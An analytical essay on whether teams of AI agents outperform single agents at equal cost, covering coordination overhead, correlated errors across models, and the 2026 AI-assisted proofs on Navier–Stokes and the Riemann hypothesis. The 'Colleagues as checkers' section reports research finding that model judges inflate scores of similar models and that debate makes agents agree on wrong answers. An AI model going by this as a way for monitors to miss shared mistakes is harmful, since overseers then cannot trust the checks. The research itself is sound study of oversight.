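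Groups like this do best at improving an existing result, as a later Polymath project shows. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known mathematician working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are no more than 70 million apart. Tao and others formed a group to reduce that number. Zhang's proof had several parts that people could improve separately, and everyone could see whether a change lowered the number. Within months they had brought it down to 4,680.

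Then James Maynard, also working alone, found a different method that gave a bound of 600, and Tao independently found a similar one. The group adopted the new approach and reached 246. The two largest advances came from individuals' ideas, which the group was very good at refining.

Some Polymath projects never reached their goals, but unfinished work can still be useful. In 2010 a group studied Paul Erdős's discrepancy problem, which asks whether every infinite sequence of +1s and −1s has regularly spaced terms whose sum gets arbitrarily far from zero. The group simplified the problem but couldn't solve it. Five years later Tao proved that the answer is yes, using the group's simplification and new results by the mathematicians Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł.

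### The cost of keeping everyone informed

The software engineer Fred Brooks gave the classic account of why groups become inefficient in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The existing programmers have to stop work to train the newcomers, and everyone then has more people to keep informed. A team of *n* people has

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

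pairs who may need to talk. Five people make 10 pairs, 50 make 1,225 and a thousand make 499,500.

If each pair of people in a team of *n* needs half an hour a week to coordinate, each person loses (*n* − 1)/2 hours. In a 40-hour week, a team of 20 has 610 hours in total left for work. The total peaks at 820 hours, for teams of 40 or 41. A team of 80 has only 40 hours left, the same as one person working alone.

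Real organisations avoid this by dividing work so that most people never need to speak to one another. Krush's analysis tree and Gowers's blog instead gave everyone a common record to read, but reading also takes time. The Polymath comments ran to about 170,000 words, which would take about eleven hours to read at the speed of a novel and much longer as mathematics. A thousand people, each writing at the same rate, would have produced more than six million words in those 37 days, or about eleven hours of reading every day.

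### Diversity against ability

If a problem is too hard for any one person, a group can solve it only if its members get stuck in different places. Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) built a model in which this matters more than how good each member is. In the model, 2,000 points are arranged in a circle, each with a random value up to 100, and searchers try to find a point with a high value. Each searcher has three step lengths, such as 3, 7 and 12. It looks that many places ahead, moves if the value there is higher, and stops when none of its steps reaches a higher value. In a group, each searcher starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when none of them can find a higher value.

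Hong and Page compared groups of the ten best individual searchers with groups of ten picked at random. With step lengths up to 12, the groups of the best averaged a value of 92.6 and the random groups 94.5. The best searchers tended to use similar steps, so they stopped in similar places. Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough random group will beat a group of the best.

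The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objected that the theorem's assumptions almost guarantee its conclusion. It assumes that wherever one searcher gets stuck short of the best point, some other searcher can make progress. A large enough random group will include all the necessary searchers, so it must reach the best point. The rival group comes from a pool so large that the group contains only copies of the best searcher, who is assumed to get stuck sometimes. Thompson argued that the theorem therefore proves nothing about real groups of people.

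Thompson's objection applies to the theorem more than to the simulation, where the ten best searchers differed from one another. But the simulation has its own weakness, which is that its values are random. A high value at one point doesn't help predict the values near it, so a searcher that does well on one circle has little advantage on the next. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) found that groups of the best searchers could win when the values were less random, because skill then carried over from one problem to another. Mathematics is surely more like that, since a person who has solved many hard problems is likely to be better than average at the next one.

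Diversity also can't help if nobody in the group can take the next step. Bostrom's office full of hacks couldn't produce *In Search of Lost Time* no matter how varied they were. The Soviet mathematicians helped Diaconis because they were both different and very good at the relevant mathematics.

### Copies instead of people

Copies of an AI model avoid some of the problems that hold human groups back. Every copy starts with the same training, so nobody has to stop work to teach a newcomer what the others already know. A developer can run thousands of copies of the best available model, whereas a human star can work in only one department at a time. Copies also don't compete for a fixed number of university posts, so the displacement that Borjas and Doran found need not recur. However, people may still have too little time to read and check all the results.

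This shared knowledge covers only what the model learned before the copies began work. When one copy discovers something new, the others have to read it, which takes computation. Brooks's arithmetic therefore still applies to new findings, though copies can read much faster than people.

The more serious difference is that copies have the same blind spots. In Thompson's reading of the theorem, the losing group is made up of identical experts, which is unrealistic for a university but fairly accurate for a model and its copies. Ten copies of a Hong–Page searcher stop exactly where one does. Copies of a language model vary more, but only within the model's range. A thousand copies of the best-informed mathematician in America in 1989 would not have known the Soviet work that Diaconis needed, though they could have rediscovered it if they were good enough and had enough time.

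## Teams of AI agents

After a hundred independent attempts at a problem, someone only has to choose among them. A hundred agents working as a team also have to divide the work, share and check their findings, and merge the pieces into one result. Each agent can then build on what the others have learned, but reading and writing messages uses tokens that could have gone into the problem.

### Three arrangements and what they cost

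In one common arrangement, a lead agent divides the task among subagents. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* describes a lead that analyses the question, plans a strategy and launches several subagents to search at once. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, this system beat a single agent by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal research test. The system used 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, so the gain may come as much from the extra tokens as from teamwork.

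Agents can also work as peers with a shared board. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) built such a system at Microsoft. Each agent reads what the others have done, announces which piece it will take, does and tests the work, merges it into the common code and starts again.

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *PACE* (2026) gives a formula for the cost. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and reading an answer costs *r* times as much as writing one, they use as many tokens as

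*K*[*T* + (*T* − 1)(*K* − 1)*r*]

separate answers. With *r* at 0.1, five agents debating for three rounds cost as much as 19 separate answers, so the fair comparison is with a vote among 19.

### Teams against single agents on equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested four team arrangements: a lead agent with subagents, a debate among peers, a hybrid of the two, and separate agents whose outputs were joined at the end. Single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and intended budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. The table gives average success rates, with the team columns showing the best and worst of the four arrangements.

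| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | 21% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 55% |
| Repairing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | 56% |

Across all the tasks and arrangements, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3 percent. Teams did much better on financial analysis because the work divides well. One agent can read official filings while another follows the news and a third studies the company's operations. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to checking the inventory and a third to the crafting, but only the third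 was needed.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. Their six benchmarks are too few to establish such a threshold, and how easily a task divides into parts seems to matter more. Single agents did equally well at financial analysis and command-line tasks, but the best team improved the score by 81 percent on financial analysis and by only 2 percent on command-line tasks.

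The budgets were probably less equal than intended. Single agents succeeded 46.6 percent of the time and teams with a lead 46.3 percent. But Kim and colleagues report three times as many successes per thousand tokens for single agents, which is impossible if both used the same number of tokens. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that Kim and colleagues matched budgets only on average and describe no limit enforced during each run. If the teams did use more tokens, the case for teams is weaker than the table suggests.

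*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with equal budgets of thinking tokens, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts. Its proposed explanation, drawn from information theory, is that an agent reading another agent's summary can't recover what the summary left out, so each handover can lose information but can't add any.

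In programming, whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent depends heavily on whether the experimenter holds cost fixed. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) let GPT-5.6 Sol delegate parts of a software project, and it typically started seven to ten subagents. They improved results slightly at several times the cost. At equal cost, the team did not outperform a single agent on either of two benchmarks. When the subagents ran on a weaker model, the team cost more than a single agent and scored lower.

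Zhan and colleagues instead fixed the time at six hours and let the total computation grow. Their agents, also running GPT-5.6 Sol, had to rebuild five large programs from scratch. One agent passed 19.3 percent of the tests on average, 8 agents passed 20.7 percent, 32 passed 26.5 percent and 128 passed 28.8 percent. On one of the programs, the document converter pandoc, increasing the team to 1,024 agents raised the score from 33.9 to 55.1 percent. Each doubling of the pandoc team added about 2.4 points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. The two studies are compatible, because a team can save time even when it saves little or no money.

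### Several small teams instead of one large one

A developer who can pay for 100 agents can split them into several teams. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, and a program scored every submission. Each agent worked for up to 12 hours. Teams had no manager, only a forum where members could post results.

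The best of ten teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 agents working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks. The best team scored 54.8 out of 100 on formalising Carleson's theorem, a result in Fourier analysis, while the best lone agent scored 19.0. Ten teams of ten also beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent on all four tasks where the researchers tested a team of 100. On two of those tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone.

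A simple model explains the pattern. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* attempts scores about

*μ* + *σaₙ*

on average, where *aₙ* is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On a machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The best of 100 agents should therefore score about 82, and the best of ten teams about 92. Teams give up some of the benefit of repeated draws but start from a much better average. A single team of 100 gets only one draw, so it needs a still higher average, and on all four tasks the average fell between 64 and 100 agents.

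Teamwork also improved scores more than extra time did. On the same task, doubling an agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score by less than one point, while having two agents work together for 6 hours raised it by 5.4 points.

Enough small teams can sometimes make up for a weaker model. One Qwen team cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. When given the budget for five Sol agents, the Qwen teams did better than Sol on four of eight tasks. Sol's scores were high but varied little from run to run, so running it again didn't help much.

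### Copies and rivals that make the same mistake

A second agent adds much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

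More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Part of this may be an artefact, because faulty answer keys account for a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found another artefact, a preference for particular answer letters that can look like shared ignorance. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found shared errors when it asked for rough numerical estimates, which involve no answer letters. Errors correlated at 0.91 between answers from the same model and 0.59 between different models. By the formula for correlated attempts given earlier, averaging any number of answers from one model is worth at most 1.1 independent estimates, and averaging answers from any number of different models is worth at most 1.7.

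People seem to differ from each other more than AI models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At these correlations, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people to about 1.9 to 2.5.

### Colleagues as checkers

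An agent that checks another agent's answer by working out its own will approve a wrong answer whenever both have made the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of stronger models that were right where the grader was wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

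Debate can make this worse by removing the agents' initial independence. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone for as many rounds. Debate was barely more accurate than a vote on the first answers, and it increased the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer.

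In a small model of how this happens in *PACE*, agents sometimes copy another agent chosen at random, whether or not it is right. Their average accuracy stays the same, but they eventually all agree. In the earlier example of 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, copying would eventually lower the accuracy of the vote from about 98 percent to 60 percent, no better than one agent.

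Real agents can be persuaded by a good argument and don't copy blindly. But *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that weaker agents tended to give in to a wrong majority instead of examining the evidence. Debate helps most when a minority can overturn the majority, and majority pressure makes that less likely.

### Attempts to make agents differ

Copies of an agent given the same instructions can behave very similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another group, where the agents were free to build anything impressive, more than half made either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that draws pictures by simulating light.

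Assigning roles to agents made little difference in the game-building experiments. Anthropic told some groups which specialist teams to form and gave others a "CEO" to hand out assignments. The games were bad under all the prompts, and Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games.

Mixing models has had uneven results. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixtures on web research. Those with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixtures that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. A weaker model may take a different approach, but it also makes more mistakes. Mixed panels work better as checkers when their members have comparable ability and the question has a definite answer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 maths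 problems, and were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions.

Separating agents works better than giving them different titles. In the forums that Wang and colleagues studied, members quickly adopted one another's best solutions, and in one run six of eight resubmitted a new leader's solution within ten minutes. This helps a small team but draws a large one towards a single approach, whereas ten separate teams can settle on ten different ones. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) separates agents from their own past by periodically making them abandon their sessions and start afresh. On one optimisation problem, a team that did this finished 15 percent above agents that worked in parallel without restarting.

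### More agents on one research task

Agents can duplicate work even in very small groups. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) examined four agents that shared notes and past attempts while rewriting a software library in assembly language, the low-level code of a processor. Two of them independently chose the same next improvement, submitted it about two minutes apart and got the same score. One then posted a note claiming its next direction so that nobody would repeat it, but another agent did. The note could prevent duplication only if the other agent reread it at the right moment.

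How many agents are useful depends on the task. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, four parallel agents beat one on three of four tasks, including by 21 percent on a programming-contest problem, but did no better at speeding up the training of nanochat, a small language model. *AutoScientists* (2026) tested groups of various sizes on research tasks, and the largest was never the best. On one biology task, the two smallest groups beat the standard group of nine, although every group of up to nine agents beat a single agent. The paper recommends treating duplicate proposals and rediscovered dead ends as signs that a team is too large.

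Agents can spread out more easily when searching for security flaws. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and 15 software projects to search, and they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents, and within those directories the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The team missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

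### Poor coordination and missing ideas

Some teams fail even though one of their agents has the skill the task requires. *MonoScale* (2026) describes a ten-agent team that had to identify a structure in a scientific image. One agent could read images, but the router, which assigns the work, kept sending the question to an agent that searched text. The same kind of team succeeded once the router had learned what each agent could do.

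Anthropic tested this kind of failure by dividing facts among four agents. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong choice, while the facts that only one of them knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models 17 to 36 percent. The groups that chose wrongly had the necessary information but failed to combine it. Better models combined it better, so a team's performance also depends on how good its members' judgement is, even when the task is only to share what they know.

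Very large teams may also do worse partly because of how they are organised. In Wang and colleagues' teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, so agents could easily lose track of older findings. Adding a manager did not help on a task about locating the source of groundwater pollution, where the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4 and teams without a manager averaged 76.5. The workers in managed teams could share findings only through the manager and had to wait for it. Agensh, where agents claimed pieces of a divisible job and could search the whole record, was still improving at 1,024 agents.

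Better organisation can't supply an idea that no agent on the team has. In *Athanor* (2026), agents ran the whole process of improving a language model after pretraining, for about $12,000. Once the system had removed most of the practical obstacles, the clearest remaining limit was the diversity of the agents' ideas. More attempts may still find the idea if the model can produce it, as fresh exploration did on Moghe and Chin's grid puzzles. But on one physics question in *LLMs as a Jury*, four different models made the same assumption about an accelerating wheel and all answered 2,500 revolutions instead of the correct 3,536, so they had no disagreement to discuss.

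## The mathematical results of 2026

In February 2026 an OpenAI model solved about five of the ten research problems in a test called First Proof. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that the work took a week, and that experts reviewed the answers and asked the model to expand on some of them. By early December AI systems had settled two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and hundreds of less famous questions. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each Millennium Prize Problem.

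Nobody designed these efforts as experiments, and they differ in several ways at once. The table gives the main facts about each, with a dash for a missing figure.

| Result (2026) | Model | Agents | Tokens, time or cost | Human guidance | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open problems, August 1 | Internal version of Astra | – | About $2,000 in all | Help with manuscripts | Lean |
| Zeros of the zeta function, August 10 | Unreleased Claude | About 60 | 31 million tokens | Encouragement | Lean, mathematicians |
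| Euler equations without a force, September | Internal OpenAI model | Nearly 100 | 50 hours | Choice of problem | – |
| Navier–Stokes with a force, September 5 | Internal OpenAI model, upgraded midway | About 10,000 | 130 billion tokens, 88 hours | Prompts, sharing of insights | Lean |
| 372 results, October 6 | Internal OpenAI model | Mostly one | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro each | Mostly one prompt | Lean for 42% |
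| Riemann hypothesis, November 20 | Claude | – | – | Choice of approach | Lean |
| Navier–Stokes without a force, November 20 | – | – | – | Two mathematicians | Computer-checkable proof |
| Invariant subspaces, December 2 | Internal Anthropic model | – | – | – | Proof checkers, researchers |

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. The prize problem is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Of the four official versions of the problem, A and B require a proof that the motion stays smooth when no outside force acts, while C and D require an example of blowup and allow a smooth outside force.

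OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents solved versions C and D. OpenAI had been training a new model since August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the new model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few easier ones. They divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They assigned A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so the agents looked for a proof and a counterexample at the same time.

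One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found blowup without any outside force. The researchers, who hadn't expected this, moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights for further prompts. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and verifying it.

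The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, or 13 million each if 10,000 agents wrote them all. Over 88 hours, that is about 41 tokens a second per agent, an ordinary speed for a commercial model. Ten thousand agents would do about 100 agent-years of work in that time, but many started late. If most joined only after a 50-hour Euler run, they had at most 38 hours, which lowers the total to about 43 agent-years and raises the speed to about 95 tokens a second.

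An agent-year contains much more output than a year of human work. At the speed of human speech, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 6,000 years to produce 130 billion tokens. Thought is faster than speech, but the human equivalent is probably still well over 100 years.

In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck estimates that the computation cost several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that.

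The agents sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes, or one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. A team of 10,000 has nearly 50 million pairs, so even if every message had been between a different pair, only about one pair in 18 would have communicated. The team therefore avoided most of the work that Brooks said goes into keeping everyone informed.

OpenAI used a better model in this run and combined almost every way of adding thinking. Its account doesn't include an attempt on Navier–Stokes with only a hundred agents, or one with ten thousand agents using an older model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the model and each kind of added thinking contributed.

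### The mathematics the agents started from

Quanta reports that the agents' strategy relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Since 2013, most people working on blowup had used computers to simulate a promising flow and then proved that the errors in the simulation were too small to matter. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa instead built a solution from infinitely many layers that each behave well alone but blow up together.

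By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used this method to prove blowup for a version of the Euler equations. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the forces added up to a rough one, which the prize problem doesn't allow. The remaining task was to keep the total force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

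Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been trying the same approach with several AI models. They made slow progress for most of a year, but by August 22 they had a Lean-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They announced it about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI had learned of their approach and might have benefited from their work with its products.

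OpenAI denies seeing their work before they published it. It said in its announcement that anonymised data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. According to Scientific American, Bubeck said that the model solved the Euler problem by a totally different method from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs.

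Whoever is right, OpenAI started its run because of the rumours. They were useful because believing that a problem has just become solvable justifies spending millions of dollars on one attempt. The strategy of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which anyone could read, was even more useful. The 130 billion tokens were therefore used to finish a proof from an advanced starting point, and finding that starting point might have taken far more.

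OpenAI's result left open whether a fluid with friction can blow up when nothing pushes it. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that it can, and with Matei Coiculescu they proved the same for the Euler equations. Terence Tao discusses both results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

### Important results on small budgets

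A month before the Navier–Stokes run, Anthropic obtained a major result about the Riemann zeta function with about one four-thousandth as many tokens. The function's zeros (the inputs that make it equal zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the zeros that matter lie on a single vertical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 percent of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2 percent.

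Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) explains that Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis itself. Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. Two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, and 30 tried to find new ideas but failed. Another 13 checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the paper. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going".

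The two sessions used 31 million tokens, which would cost about $1,550 at the price Willison used for Astra. If Sumner had stopped after the 650 failures, he might have concluded that Claude had reached its limit on this subject. Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. Anthropic used a similar prompt when Claude disproved another well-known conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture.

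Claude's main step was to combine an existing line of research by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with one by Bombieri. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the mathematician James Maynard says the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that this result seems to provide one. So although most of the subagents found nothing useful, the successful ones did more than fill in routine details.

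OpenAI published solutions to ten other problems on August 1, including new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in many dimensions. Nobody had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least ten years. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, at the public price of GPT-5.6 Sol. That averages about $200 per problem if the figure covers all ten, but Willison (2026) understood it as less than $2,000 for each problem. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean code contains no "sorry", which marks a step that still lacks a proof.

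Willison also noticed that OpenAI did not say how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve. For its next large release, on October 6, OpenAI said it had given a model about 4,000 problems. It published results on 372 of them, or 9.3 percent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes 63 percent of the 372 as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions to special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 234 of the 4,000 problems, or 6 percent, whereas OpenAI had previously announced a success rate of 45 percent.

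According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost every result came from one agent given one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this is 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. They argue that the typical result therefore can't have come from a team of 10,000 agents.

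Failed attempts cost money too. If each failure cost as much as each success, OpenAI paid for nearly eleven attempts per published result, bringing the cost of each result to about $1,100 to $10,800. The same success rate would raise the average cost of the ten August results from $200 to about $2,150. These costs are still low compared with employing a mathematician for a year, but the model probably solved the problems that suited it best, so spending another $10,000 on one of the remaining problems might achieve nothing.

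One exception was an October result in which the model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the relevant zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The proof implies that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8), compared with *x*^(1/2) under the hypothesis. For *x* = 10²⁴, these limits are about 10²¹ and 10¹². OpenAI did not obtain this proof by its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues assume that it took far more than three hours of computation.

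### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on November 20, written in 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days to read it. But nobody has to read a Lean proof to know that it is valid, because a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and a few stated assumptions.

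What the kernel can't check is whether the theorem in the code means what people think it means. A developer could accidentally define "zero" in a way that makes the Riemann hypothesis trivial, and Lean would accept the proof. In November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about Lean proofs by AI, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reports. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four a day after the release:

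1. The statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics, and experts had examined it there, so Alpöge could not have adapted it to suit his proof.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output file.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
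4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

Two of these checkers come with proofs that they can never accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that another independent checker checked the whole proof, which has about 21 times as many files as Mathlib, in less than 28 minutes.

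Such precautions are worthwhile because errors in Lean's kernel have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. But Aaronson (2026) points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody has had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several without certificates have failed. At first, 42 percent of the October results had certificates, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in those certificates matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs from the whole collection and repaired 14.

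*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge describes a larger role for himself than people had in most of the other results. He writes that he proposed combining two quite different ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and that he found the right setting for trying this on the real problem. He says that from then on Claude supplied ideas that astonished him, and that it "far outpaced" him near the end.

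The proof adapts Stepanov's argument for a related problem, which involves counting how many times certain functions vanish at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. Alpöge and Claude imitated them with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge singles out Claude's proposed chain length, √*X* for a sum of length *X*, as the sort of step that would shock other mathematicians.

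Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* likewise concludes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. But Alpöge's account is the only first-hand one, and it doesn't show whether Claude would have found the approach without him. It also leaves unclear how many tokens the work used. If a line of Lean takes about ten tokens, writing out the final proof once would take 170 million, more than five times as many as all of Claude's earlier work on the zeros. The failed attempts could have used many times that.

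### Better models or bigger budgets

In nearly all of these cases, the developer used a new model. OpenAI had been training its model for only four days when it started on the Millennium problems. Astra produced the ten August results before its release, and Anthropic used unreleased versions of Claude for the zeta zeros and the invariant subspace problem. People had worked on some of these problems for a century, and developers could have given earlier models large budgets to try them. It therefore seems likely that better models made most of the results possible, and that larger budgets then extended the range of problems they could solve.

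A rerun with an older model or a smaller budget would test this, but no developer seems to have published one. The closest substitute is the series of attempts on the Riemann hypothesis. By August, Claude had tried to prove it and had instead found the result about 67.2 percent of the zeros. OpenAI's agents tried in September, along with the other Millennium problems, and did not report a proof. In October an OpenAI model ruled out zeros beyond 7/8, and in November Claude and Alpöge proved the whole hypothesis.

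Better models may explain the success in November, but so may Alpöge's guidance and the new mathematics available to him. The timeline in his letter begins with another result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends with the proof on November 16. Maynard had said in August that there was "no pathway" from methods like those behind the 67.2 percent result to the Riemann hypothesis, and the November proof used a different method. The August model might never have found that proof, even if it had run for longer.

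The case for large budgets rests mainly on Navier–Stokes, and even that evidence is uncertain. Suppose a group of 100 agents had a 1 percent chance of finding the proof in the time available. A hundred such groups working separately would have had a 63 percent chance, so the additional agents would have been decisive even without teamwork. But if one group of 100 had a 50 percent chance, most of the 10,000 agents were unnecessary. OpenAI had one success with one very large group, which could happen in either case. The October results, which came from the same internal model or a later version of it, make the second possibility more plausible because they show how much one agent could do in a few hours.

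Repeating the Navier–Stokes run would cost millions of dollars, but the October results allow a much cheaper test. Giving an older model the same budget on all 372 problems would cost about $37,000 to $370,000 by Leech and colleagues' estimates. Increasing the budget tenfold would then show how many of the remaining problems the model could solve with more thinking. It would need to work without web access because it could now read the solutions online.

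### Proofs that nobody understands yet

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems. But they objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding the subject, which is what mathematicians want.

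Ten weeks later, the Riemann proof left the widest gap yet between knowing that a result is true and understanding why. Mathematicians know the hypothesis is true, but Quanta reports that experts can't make sense of Alpöge's outline of the argument. One wrote that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Aaronson expects people to need years to extract the ideas and explain them in their own terms.

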